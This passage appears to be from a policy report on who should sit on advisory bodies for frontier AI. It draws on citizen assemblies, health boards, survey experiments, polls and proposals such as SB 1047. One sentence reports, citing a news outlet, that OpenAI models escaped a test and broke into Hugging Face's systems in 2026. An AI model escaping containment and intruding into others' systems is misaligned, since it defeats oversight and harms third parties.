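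The committee approved a higher limit on radiation from mobile antennas, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels' citizen committee brings city one step closer to 5G rollout*. The regional government then drafted a law to raise the limit from 6 volts per metre to 14.57 outdoors and 9.19 indoors. The outdoor limit would allow almost six times as much power, because power rises with the square of field strength. Environment minister Alain Maron said the draft put the committee's main recommendations into effect, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels government approves increase in 5G radiation standards*.

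However, an earlier regional government had agreed with telecom companies in 2018 on a limit of about 14.5 volts per metre. The committee may therefore have made an existing plan easier to defend without changing it much. Critics accused Maron's party, the Greens, of using the committee to avoid responsibility for 5G, which many of its voters disliked.

The follow-up rules are stronger than Ireland's. Within six to nine months, the government and parliament must report what they have done about each recommendation, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Shortcut 9 Deliberative Committees*. The MPs who sat on the committee are responsible for the follow-up, whereas an Irish politician could support a recommendation in the Convention and then do nothing about it. The citizens also return to discuss the results and respond.

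Simon and Vrydagh interviewed eight MPs and six officials, organisers and other specialists about the first five committees, and no interviewee called the committees a failure. Simon and Vrydagh did not interview lay members, who might have been less positive. They observed that some MPs had disproportionate influence because those MPs knew more about the subject and were used to debating. They could not tell how far the recommendations came from the lay members.

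Some MPs also tried to influence a committee from outside the room, which a count of speeches at the tables would miss. When citizens on the biodiversity committee wanted to protect a disputed piece of open land, Socialist MPs pressed the lead organiser to rule the subject out, but the organisers refused.

Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases, suggests giving citizens time to prepare without the politicians. The citizens could then arrive with their own questions and priorities. This would cost little, but it would not prevent pressure on the organisers.

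### Elected and appointed members in Saskatchewan

Elected and appointed members who sit together may disagree about whom they serve. From 1995, the public elected eight of the twelve members of most district health boards in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, according to the Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan's *Regionalization of health*. The other four were appointed. The boards ran local health services but depended on the province for money and had to follow its rules.

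In early 1997, researchers surveyed all 357 members, and 275 replied. Elected and appointed members mostly agreed about health policy, but elected members were more suspicious of the provincial government.

| Opinion | Elected members | Appointed members |
|---|---|---|
| Boards are legally responsible for things they cannot sufficiently control | 82% | 64% |
| Boards have less authority than members expected | 64% | 42% |
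| Reform is more about reducing spending than improving health | 47% | 29% |
| Elected members have more legitimacy in the community | 55% | 23% |
| I am most accountable to the residents of my ward | 17% | 3% |

The survey does not show that elections caused these differences. People who distrust the government may be more likely to run for office, and officials may avoid appointing them. The survey also recorded opinions, not votes, so it would not have detected whether elected members made different decisions about, say, closing a hospital.

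The last row suggests that few elected members saw themselves as local delegates. About three-quarters of all members felt most accountable to everyone in their district, and 91% said they would support a decision they thought right even if most of the community opposed it. That answer doesn't fit well with the pandering that Maskin and Tirole's model predicts for officials who mainly want to stay in office, but it is easy to give to a researcher. About a third admitted that public pressure had sometimes forced their board into decisions it would not otherwise have made.

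Most members (84%) thought the differences between the elected and appointed groups disappeared over time. They may have learned from each other, or they may all have come to rely on the same managers for information. Relying on the same managers would be worrying for a body meant to bring in outside views, because its members could become more alike without becoming better informed.

Turnout in the 1999 elections was about 10%. After a review in 2001, the province merged its 32 health districts into 12 and appointed all the board members.

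### New Zealand's health boards

New Zealand used a similar mixture nationally from 2001. Voters elected seven members of each district health board, and the health minister chose the chair and could appoint up to four more members. Ministers could use their appointments to correct imbalances in the election result. The law required them to aim for at least two Māori members on each board, and for a share of Māori members that matched the Māori share of the district's population. A lottery could have used quotas to meet these targets, but it could not have chosen an accountant for a board in financial trouble.

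Accountability was confusing. Voters could replace the elected members every three years, but the whole board answered to the minister, who provided most of its money. In 2008 the minister dismissed the Hawke's Bay board, including its elected members, and put a commissioner in charge. After a change of government, a new minister reinstated the elected members. A patient whose operation was cancelled could reasonably blame the members they had elected, the members the minister had appointed, or the minister's budget.

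Turnout was usually between 40% and 50%, much higher than in Saskatchewan, probably because people voted for the boards and their local councils at the same time. In 2020 a government review nevertheless recommended appointing all board members. In July 2022 the government instead abolished all 20 boards and moved most of their work to a national agency. The government's main complaint was that people's care depended too much on where they lived. The abolition is weak evidence against mixed membership, since 20 fully appointed boards could have produced the same inequalities.

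An advisory body would avoid some of this confusion because it would not run hospitals. But if its elected members campaigned on one position and the joint report took another, voters would still need to know who had opposed the change. Publishing individual votes would help, although it might make members less willing to compromise.

### Limits on doctors and scientists

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility clinics and embryo research in the United Kingdom, combines experts with lay members by law. In 1984, the government's Warnock committee had recommended that the regulator have substantial lay membership and a lay chair, because the committee thought decisions about embryos involved public values as well as medicine.

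Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, ministers appoint all the members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The chair and deputy chair cannot be current or former doctors, people who have worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, or people who have helped decide to fund research involving such work. At least a third, but fewer than half, of the other members must come from these groups.

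These limits can leave ministers very little choice. If the authority has 12 members including the chair and deputy, specialists must make up at least a third but less than half of the other ten, so exactly four of the 12 would be specialists.

The minimum number of specialists ensures that somebody can explain the science and challenge a clinic's claims. The maximum prevents specialists from winning a vote on their own, but they can still dominate a discussion, because few other members can check a doctor's claim that a procedure is safe. A lay chair may help more than the lay majority, because the chair can ask for a second opinion or delay a decision.

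The lay members are also not a sample of the public. Ministers have appointed lawyers, clergy and academics, and opponents of embryo research have long complained that ministers rarely appoint anyone who opposes it. A legal limit on one kind of expert therefore guarantees some independence from that profession but not a variety of opinions. The EU Advisory Forum's stakeholder seats offer more variety, but their holders represent interests, while the authority's members are supposed to judge each case for themselves.

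### One room or two groups

The authority has sometimes consulted experts and the public separately before combining their advice. It did this for mitochondrial donation, which uses healthy mitochondria (structures that supply a cell's energy) from a donor's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. Between 2011 and 2016, a panel of scientists reviewed the technique's safety and effectiveness four times. In 2012, the authority consulted the public on the ethics of the technique through workshops, a representative survey and an open questionnaire.

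The workshops and survey found general support, while most people who answered the open questionnaire were opposed. The authority told the government in 2013 that the public broadly supported the technique if it was safe enough. Critics could object to that summary because they could see the separate results. If the same people had sat on one panel with the scientists, a joint recommendation might have hidden their disagreement. Parliament legalised the technique in 2015, and the authority approved its cautious use in late 2016, after the scientists' last review.

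Ireland's work on abortion also kept two groups apart, citizens and politicians. After the Citizens' Assembly reported in 2017, a parliamentary committee examined its recommendations before the full parliament debated them. The assembly had supported allowing abortion for serious but non-fatal foetal abnormalities, and the committee did not. Anyone comparing the two reports could see where the politicians disagreed with the citizens. In Brussels, by contrast, an MP could have talked citizens out of a similar proposal before anyone wrote it down.

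When lay members and experts sit together, they work faster and can correct misunderstandings more easily. Suppose a body is considering whether a company should release an AI model that can find security flaws in software. If a lay member proposes testing the model against every program in use, an engineer could explain within minutes that this is impossible, and the lay member could suggest testing it against hospital systems instead. Separate groups might need weeks for the same exchange. But if the engineer begins by presenting a three-month delay as the longest realistic option, the lay members may never discuss a year-long delay.

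Separate groups could reduce that risk by taking turns:

1. Experts publish what the tests found, what remains unknown and where they disagree.
2. Citizens discuss which risks they would accept, and send the experts questions and draft recommendations.
3. Experts answer in writing and explain why any proposal would not work.
4. Citizens revise their recommendations, or keep them and give their reasons.

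The experts could still influence the citizens, but they would do so in writing, so other experts could challenge what they wrote. An expert might also present a value judgement as a technical fact, for example by calling a safeguard "adequate" without saying how many failures they would tolerate. The citizens would need independent advice to catch this.

If different kinds of members sat on separate bodies, officials could pick whichever body's advice they preferred, as with Canada's separate AI councils, unless they had to answer both publicly. A mixed body gives officials one set of recommendations to answer, but they may still reject some of them, as the Irish government did with the Constitutional Convention's.

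The Turku experiment compared groups with and without politicians, but did not test whether two separate groups that respond to each other do better than one mixed group. Researchers could test this by giving the same evidence to several mixed groups and several pairs of separate groups, with both experts and citizens assigned at random. They could then compare how many factual errors remain in the recommendations, and ask each citizen privately whether the final version reflects their view.

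## Which compositions does the public accept as legitimate?

Most of the opinions reported so far came from people who sat on a body, voted for its members or followed its work closely. Hardly anyone affected by advice on frontier AI will do any of these things. The wider public's belief that a body has a right to be heeded (its perceived legitimacy) may depend not only on who the members are, but also on what they recommend and whether anyone acts on it.

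### Separating composition from everything else

Researchers cannot separate these influences by studying attitudes to real bodies. If Irish voters trusted a citizens' assembly more than a parliamentary committee, the reason might be its members, its subject or its recommendations. Researchers therefore describe an invented decision to people and vary the details at random. In a Norwegian design, *Deliberative Mini-Publics as Political Decision Mechanism*, respondents imagine that their municipality consults a panel of residents chosen by lot. Some read that the panel is considering a merger of municipalities, and others a ban on begging. With enough respondents, random assignment should make the groups alike in age, politics and everything else, so a sizeable difference in their answers must come from the words that changed.

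People who read that experts made a decision may assume it was a better decision and approve of it for that reason, rather than because of who made it. Researchers can limit such assumptions by stating the outcome in every version of the text, but they cannot prevent others.

### Expertise and resemblance

*The Legitimacy of Representation* (Arnesen and Peters, 2017) reports a survey experiment in Norway on how people's willingness to accept a decision depends on who made it, how the decision-makers were chosen and what they decided. People were more willing to accept a decision from a group of people like themselves, and from a group chosen for its expertise. An unfavourable decision also reduced acceptance less when the decision-makers resembled them. When asked directly, members of traditionally disadvantaged groups tended to value resemblance more than other people did.

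A body on frontier AI would probably have to combine specialists with lay members to be both expert and representative of ordinary people. Few people who can evaluate an advanced model resemble a truck driver or a care worker.

Not everyone wants representatives from their own background, either. *Upward Representation Bias* reports an experiment in which 17,964 people in France, Germany, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden chose between political candidates. People of lower socio-economic status tended to prefer politicians of higher status, even when they knew that this would leave their own views less well represented. Voters may want different things from politicians than from members of an advisory panel, but the result is a reason not to assume that warehouse workers would trust a panel more if it included warehouse workers.

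Gender has a more consistent effect. *All Male Panels Erode Citizens’ Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2018) describes an experiment in which a representative sample of Americans each read an invented news article about an eight-member state legislative committee reviewing its sexual harassment policy. The committee was either all male or balanced between men and women, and it either raised or lowered the penalties.

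When the committee was balanced, both men and women rated its procedure as fairer, trusted the institution more and were more willing to go along with the result, whichever way the committee decided. This was true of both Republicans and Democrats. The committee's composition affected people's view of the decision itself only when the committee lowered the penalties.

Clayton and her colleagues repeated the experiment with penalties for mistreating farm animals, a subject not closely connected to women's rights. Respondents again rated the balanced committee's procedure higher, but not its decision. A balanced AI body might well get the same benefit. But the researchers compared balanced committees with committees that had no women, so their findings apply to a body like Estonia's first AI council, which had only men, and not to the difference between 19 and 20 women on a panel of 40.

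*Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy* (2025) surveyed more than 17,000 people in 12 democracies and found that they strongly preferred gender-balanced local councils to all-male ones, even when quotas had produced the balance.

### Experts as advisers and as decision-makers

How much people accept experts seems to depend on the experts' role in making policy. In a 2017 experiment, 7,357 people in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Italy and Greece each chose between two ways of making policy on a single issue. The options randomly varied who designed the policy, who made the final decision and who carried it out.

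| Task given to independent experts | Compared with | Change in the chance that people chose the process, all issues | Change on climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy | National government | +9 percentage points | +18 |
| Making the final decision | Vote in parliament | No significant difference | +7.5 |
| Carrying it out | Cross-party parliamentary committee | +9 | +18 |

Designing a policy is the closest of these tasks to giving advice, so people seem comfortable with unelected experts as advisers. They also did not object to experts making the final decision, except in Poland, where people preferred a parliamentary vote by 8 points. But overall, people preferred a referendum to a parliamentary vote by about 5 points, so their acceptance of experts did not reflect a general wish to hand power to specialists.

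The effect of involving experts in climate policy may have less to do with technical difficulty than with what people think of climate scientists. Security and counter-terrorism are technical too, yet the gains from involving experts there (10 points for design and 12 for carrying out the policy) were not clearly larger than on immigration or same-sex partnerships. Frontier AI may therefore not resemble climate policy in this respect, even though both are technical.

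The experiment also described the experts as independent, and respondents had no reason to doubt it. An AI body would have to persuade people that its experts are independent, and critics have questioned the independence of the UN's AI panel.

### Members drawn from the public

In *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020) looked at whether people accept an assembly because its members seem like them. They surveyed 1,018 people in Northern Ireland after a one-day citizens' assembly of 49 members on the region's constitutional future. Respondents read how the organisers had chosen the members, then rated from 0 to 10 how far the members were "people like me" with similar experiences and backgrounds. The average rating was 6.1, compared with 2.5 for politicians.

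Each extra point of resemblance was associated with about 0.65 points more support for advisory citizens' assemblies in general and 0.57 points more willingness to accept this assembly's result, both on scales from 0 to 10. These figures control for age, education, political interest and several other traits. But the study was not a randomized experiment, so the relationship could also arise because people who already liked the idea of an assembly were readier to see its members as like themselves.

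People also wanted the other side included. On a scale from 0 to 10, unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, gave an average of 7.8 to the importance of including nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Nationalists gave 7.9 to including unionists. Respondents gave only 4.3 to including politicians, which weakens the case for mixed bodies such as Ireland's Constitutional Convention, where politicians held a third of the seats.

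An experiment with 1,308 Irish residents in late 2022 tested the effect of resemblance more directly. Respondents gave their opinion on a universal basic income, then read that parliament had decided against their wishes. Some also read that a citizens' assembly had already recommended the same decision. When the assembly closely mirrored the population, respondents' ratings of the procedure's fairness and their willingness to accept the decision were both about 0.6 standard deviations higher than when parliament decided alone. (Standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.)

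Small imbalances removed much of this gain. The gain in fairness fell by about half when the assembly had 5 percentage points too many university graduates, and by about as much when it had 5 points too many people who disagreed with the respondent. When the excess of people who disagreed reached 20 points, the gain disappeared.

This standard is hard to meet. If a lottery without quotas picks 99 people from a population split evenly on an issue, one side will be over-represented by at least 5 percentage points almost a third of the time. Organisers can correct this with quotas, but only if they choose the right traits. The assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland had no quota for attitudes to AI, although an imbalance in attitudes did the most damage in the Irish experiment.

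However, respondents in the experiment read the exact size of each imbalance, which most people would never learn about a real assembly. Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018 had too many highly educated and better-off members, but the Irish media gave this little attention. People may have accepted the assembly partly because they did not know about the imbalance.

### Losing, and seeing the advice ignored

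A favourable outcome usually affects acceptance more than any feature of the procedure. People who get the decision they want tend to consider the process fair however the decision was made, so researchers often study only people who didn't get the decision they wanted. If an AI body recommends delaying a model, people who wanted a delay will probably accept almost any membership. The body's composition therefore matters mainly for acceptance among people who wanted the model released.

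The Northern Ireland survey is an exception. The assembly's members preferred to stay in the United Kingdom, but after Pow and colleagues controlled for resemblance and other traits, respondents who shared that preference were hardly more willing to accept the result than those who opposed it. The assembly was an academic exercise with no official standing, so respondents may have felt they had little to lose.

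Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested what happens when parliament or voters overrule an assembly. They asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, then told all of them that the final decision had gone against their wishes. A third read nothing about an assembly, a third read that an assembly had recommended what they wanted but had been overruled, and a third read that an assembly had recommended the opposite and the final decision had followed it. Half the respondents were told that parliament had made the final decision, and the other half that voters had made it in a referendum.

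The average ratings below, on scales from 0 to 10, follow from the coefficients that Germann and colleagues published.

| Role of the citizens' assembly | Fairness, parliament decides | Fairness, referendum decides | Acceptance, parliament decides | Acceptance, referendum decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Assembly followed | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Assembly overruled | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

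Averaged over both ways of deciding, an assembly whose advice prevailed raised the losers' ratings of fairness by almost one point and of acceptance by 0.6. An overruled assembly raised fairness by half a point and had no clear effect on acceptance. A referendum had a larger effect than either, adding about 1.5 points to fairness and 1.2 to acceptance.

Germann and colleagues concluded that an assembly's benefits largely depend on somebody following its advice, but their design allows another explanation. Every respondent got a decision they didn't want, so whenever parliament followed the assembly's advice, the assembly had disagreed with the respondent. Learning that well-informed fellow citizens disagreed with them might have made the decision easier for respondents to accept, whether or not parliament followed the advice. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also have to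 study people who got the decision they wanted.

People were no less satisfied when the assembly was ignored than when none was held, and it made no detectable difference whether politicians or voters overruled it. That may reassure officials who fear a backlash, but van Dijk and Lefevere reported in 2023 that ignoring an assembly can have a negative effect. Responses to a single hypothetical decision also cannot show how people react to repeated refusals. The French government rejected 53% of the proposals from its Citizens' Convention for Climate and changed another 37%, leaving about one in ten intact. People who saw this may expect less of the next assembly.

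The assembly's benefits appeared mainly among people with little trust in politicians, who are also the hardest for governments to convince. But the sample had too few people with little education or little interest in politics, so the effect on the wider population could be larger or smaller.

Officials who reject advice can explain why. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and co-authors found that people gave politicians more credit for listening and explaining than for following majority opinion. However, people who disliked the decision found it hard to believe that politicians had listened. Written reasons are still worth requiring, but they may be least persuasive to people who dislike the decision.

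### Whom people want in charge of AI

Polls on AI show broad support for oversight, but pollsters ask about governments, companies and experts far more often than about the members of a particular body. Between 2024 and 2025, researchers in Italy, Denmark, Britain and South Korea asked 24,493 people in 11 countries whether they supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. According to Social Europe (2026), support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Respondents supported national and wider governance about equally. They may have had very different authorities in mind, since "independent" does not specify who would appoint the members.

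American voters want the government to act on AI but doubt that it can. In January 2026, 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly (Fox News, *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, 2026). In May, 54% of another 1,002 registered voters said the technology industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility for AI, while 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments (Fox News, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

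"Responsibility" can mean the authority to write the rules or the duty to fix the harm, so someone who blames technology companies for AI's harms could give the same answer as someone who wants them to regulate themselves. The answers therefore don't show that Americans trust technology companies most.

Elected politicians do not have much of an advantage on AI either. In an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll, 67% of American adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought that either main party would handle it better (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control.

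Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set safeguards for AI. Democrats and independents trusted the federal government much less, which he attributes to Republican control of Washington. In the January poll, by contrast, 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement had confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. If people judge appointed members by who appointed them, a change of president could reverse which party's voters trust a body, even if its members stayed the same.

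People also say they want a say themselves. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI development. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose unsuccessful campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed, sponsored the poll. Voters would prefer almost any group to billionaires, so the result leaves open whether they would also prefer the public to scientists or Congress. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. Many people may want the right to take part without intending to use it, much as most people who registered for ICANN's election never voted.

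Poll wording can also hide what people mean. Rowland's *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reported that 64% of voters favoured regulation in an April 2025 poll of 2,527 registered voters, commissioned by The Center Square, an American news service. That total combines the 33% who chose an answer calling AI a threat to humanity and the 31% who chose one saying it would eliminate many jobs. Both answers called for federal regulation, but the two groups might want very different people on an AI body.

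None of these polls varied who would sit on such a body. An experiment could describe a panel that advises on the release of a new model, and randomly vary whether the members are experts or lay people, who chose them, whether any work for an AI company, what they recommend and whether the government follows the advice. Detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in acceptance between two versions of a feature would take about 1,600 people per version. Because every respondent reads one version of every feature, the same 3,200 people could test all the features at once, although measuring how the features interact would take many more.

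### What approval cannot establish

Researchers tell respondents in an experiment who the members are, but few people outside the experiment know. Even in Ireland, where a citizens' assembly had helped bring about a referendum on abortion, about two-thirds of voters had heard of the assembly and only half could identify basic features such as random selection. If an assembly raised fairness ratings by one point among people who had heard of it and had no effect on the rest, the average gain across such a population would be about two-thirds of a point. It would be smaller for most AI bodies, which are far less well known.

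People will answer questions about a body they have never heard of. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. If a poll found that 60% of people trusted the UN's AI panel, many of them might be judging the UN, scientists or AI itself. Pollsters could check by first asking whether respondents had heard of the panel, and by also asking about an invented one for comparison.

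Public approval does not give a body normative legitimacy, meaning the right to be heeded. In the American experiment, women's presence on the committee made people more accepting of a decision to weaken penalties for sexual harassment. In Norway too, people were more accepting of unwelcome decisions when the decision-makers resembled them. A company could exploit this by seating ten ordinary people on a panel, publicizing their membership and letting its own staff write the report. The public might find the advice more acceptable even though the ten members had changed nothing in it. To judge whether the panel deserved to be heeded, people would need to know whether its members heard opposing evidence, could publish a dissent and influenced the text.

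The political theorist Cristina Lafont makes a similar objection to citizens' assemblies, even well-run ones. She argues that people who did not take part have no particular reason to endorse the result. By the end, the members have heard experts and debated for days, so they no longer think like the population they resembled at the start. She calls accepting their conclusions without following their reasoning "blind deference".

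Pow and colleagues reply that people can form a bond with members who seem like them, and that they keep a kind of control because they decide for themselves how attached they feel. Their survey supports the claim that people form such bonds, but Lafont asks whether people have good reason to defer, and feeling attached to a member doesn't let anyone question or remove that member. Her objection applies at least as strongly to a committee of appointed experts, whose reasoning most people would find even harder to follow. It is weaker when an assembly publishes its evidence and arguments for public debate, because people can then accept or reject its advice on the merits.

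## Which composition would suit the tasks proposed for a frontier AI body?

The bodies proposed for frontier AI differ so much partly because they would do different jobs. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay published in August 2026, separates four tasks that people often treat as one: judging technical evidence of danger, setting acceptable risk, responding to an emergency, and reviewing past decisions.

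One incident can raise all four. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) recounts how, in 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After such an incident, specialists have to work out how the models escaped and whether others could. Officials may have to decide whether to shut something down before they know the answer. Somebody has to decide what chance of a repeat is worth accepting for the benefits of the technology. Later, somebody should check whether the company and its regulators acted properly.

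### What each task needs

| Task | Expertise | Secrecy | Speed | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging technical evidence | Very high | High, since details of a weakness can help attackers | Days to weeks | Low, since the question is one of fact |
| Setting acceptable risk | Enough to understand the consequences | Low | Months | High |
| Responding to an emergency | High | High at first | Hours to days | High, but voters or citizens can grant it in advance |
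| Reviewing past decisions | Moderate, with specialist help | Lower as time passes | Months | High, with independence from those under review |

The August essay proposes citizens' assemblies for setting values and for later review. It advises against asking them to diagnose a technical incident, because they work slowly, usually lack the specialised knowledge, and might spread dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had already set.

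To set such a limit, citizens could decide, for example, that failing to stop an attack is 50 times as bad as shutting down a model for a week unnecessarily. Officials should then shut the model down whenever specialists put the chance of an attack above about 2% (1 in 51). Citizens can settle the ratio in advance, without time pressure, so that specialists only have to estimate the chance of an attack on the day.

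The tasks are harder to separate when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose citizens would allow the release of a model if the chance that it helps cause a major cyberattack is below 1 in 1,000 a year, and specialists put the chance somewhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. The limit lies inside that range, so somebody still has to decide whether to allow the release despite the uncertainty, which is a question of value. Citizens who set a limit therefore also need to set a standard of proof, as the Cambridge board did when it demanded proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt.

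### California's appointed board

California's legislature came close to creating an appointed body for frontier AI in 2024. *SB 1047*, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

| Seats | Who would have appointed them |
|---|---|
| One member of the open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One member of the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
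| One expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly, the lower house |
| Two members with no stated qualification | Senate Rules Committee |

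This is a good list for judging technical evidence, because few people understand both biological weapons and attacks on power grids. But the board would also have made decisions about acceptable risk. A state agency would have written yearly rules on which models the law covered and how auditors should check them, along with guidance on preventing "unreasonable risks", and the board would have had to approve all of it before it took effect. How much risk is unreasonable is not a technical question, yet only the two Senate seats were open to a lay member. The same bill did reserve places for labour organisations and public interest advocates on a planned 14-member group to design a public computing cluster.

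The board's independence was doubtful. Members could serve for up to eight years and had to be "free of direct and indirect external influence", but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at will. The governor would have chosen the executive officer and a majority of the board. A firmer rule barred members from any financial interest in a company that the board regulated. This would probably have kept employees of the largest developers out of even the industry seat, which could have gone to someone from a smaller company.

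The bill's failure is weak evidence about this design. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor objected that the law would apply to the most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He mentioned the board without criticising its membership. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) records that he then convened a working group on frontier models. The law he signed the following year requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates based on "multistakeholder input" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). SB 1047 would have made its board independent of that department.

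### Citizens who choose a model's constitution

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, would give citizens the task of setting values. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), he proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. After a three-month briefing, they would serve for two years and choose three constitutions (statements of how a model should behave).

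Members would choose from existing drafts rather than write their own. Drafts could come from AI companies, universities, non-profits or anyone who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, would check the drafts for gaps and dangers and test how models trained on them behave. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three constitutions. Other companies could ignore the council, though Frazier expects few to give up such profitable work.

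Choosing between finished drafts would avoid the vagueness of the Belgian and Swiss assemblies' advice, since a company can train a model on a complete document. Members would also need little secret information. But they could not combine the best parts of two drafts, at least in the first round, and companies could pick whichever of the three constitutions restricted them least.

The voting rule would therefore matter a great deal, but Frazier does not specify one. If each member had one vote and the three most popular drafts won, 26 of the 100 members could guarantee a place for their favourite, because the other 74 could not give three rival drafts 26 votes each. Just over a quarter of the council could approve a lenient constitution for the whole industry. Requiring a majority for each draft would prevent this, although the council might then struggle to agree on three.

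Frazier's council would be poorly suited to the other tasks, but he doesn't assign it most of them. He leaves the technical question of whether a model follows its constitution to CAISI. If capabilities advance and a constitution becomes inadequate, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments. His plan is in effect a mixed arrangement, in which lay members choose the values and government specialists test the results.

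### A global consultation in three tiers

In her August 2026 essay, Landemore tries to reconcile broad participation with speed. She would start with the fastest method and let slower ones correct it:

1. AI models would question people around the world and produce an interim statement, within months, of what they want AI to do and never to do.
2. Participants would discuss the questions with each other online, with AI facilitators, and revise the statement.
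3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier work.

The result would be a constitution for AI with roughly the force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. It would be suitable for setting broad values but much less useful for deciding about a particular model, because a statement that most of the world accepts is unlikely to include a limit on the acceptable number of cyberattacks.

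Landemore would rely on the chatbot companies for the first tier because nobody else can reach so many people at once. OpenAI reported more than a billion monthly users in June 2026, but that is only about one person in eight, and this approach would leave out people who avoid AI. The models might also distort the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent.

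She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. But American women waited until 1920 for a constitutional right to vote, so the comparison is less reassuring than she intends. If companies train their models on the interim statement, it may shape how billions of people use AI before the global assembly first meets. An expiry date on the interim statement would give everyone a reason to finish the later tiers.

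### A witness to a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, agreeing on safety standards among companies in democratic countries and, where possible, coordinating with China. Altman agreed and also promised to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Elon Musk supported the call.

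Governments were less receptive. Eunews reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the companies they were free to slow down on their own, and that China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering. Yet the idea is popular with Americans. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

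Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and its first digital minister, responded that month with a plan for a global citizens' assembly. They compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but does so only from fear that somebody else will leave first. Landemore and Tang think that overcoming this fear in an AI slowdown requires verification that everyone is keeping to it and a witness whom all sides believe. An assembly independent of both companies and governments might reassure a rival government, while evaluators hired by the companies and working to the companies' own thresholds would not.

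A believable witness could change whether a company slows down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown everyone keeps is worth 3 to each company, racing is worth 2 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. A company should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is above two-thirds. If it has four rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to keep the agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is 65.6%, so it races. If the witness raises the company's confidence in each rival to 95%, that chance rises to 81% and the company slows down.

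This works only if the race is a stag hunt. If racing while everyone else slowed down were worth 4, a company that trusted its rivals completely would still race, and no witness could change that. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes, suggests he sees the race this way. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. A penalty large enough to cut that payoff from 4 to below 3 would make the race a stag hunt again, but somebody would need the power to impose it.

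A witness also depends on what inspectors can see. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk company Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm confidently that China had stopped does not yet exist. Citizens chosen by lot could not find a hidden data centre, so they could only make the inspectors' findings more credible, and that credibility could be fragile. A lottery in China would probably need a population list that the government controls, and Americans might doubt whether a Chinese member could safely contradict Beijing.

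The assembly could be more useful in choosing the thresholds. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies define when a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Inspectors cannot report that every company is keeping to the same limit until one exists. An assembly is better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable than to inspection, though specialists would have to turn its decision into tests.

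### Objections and replies

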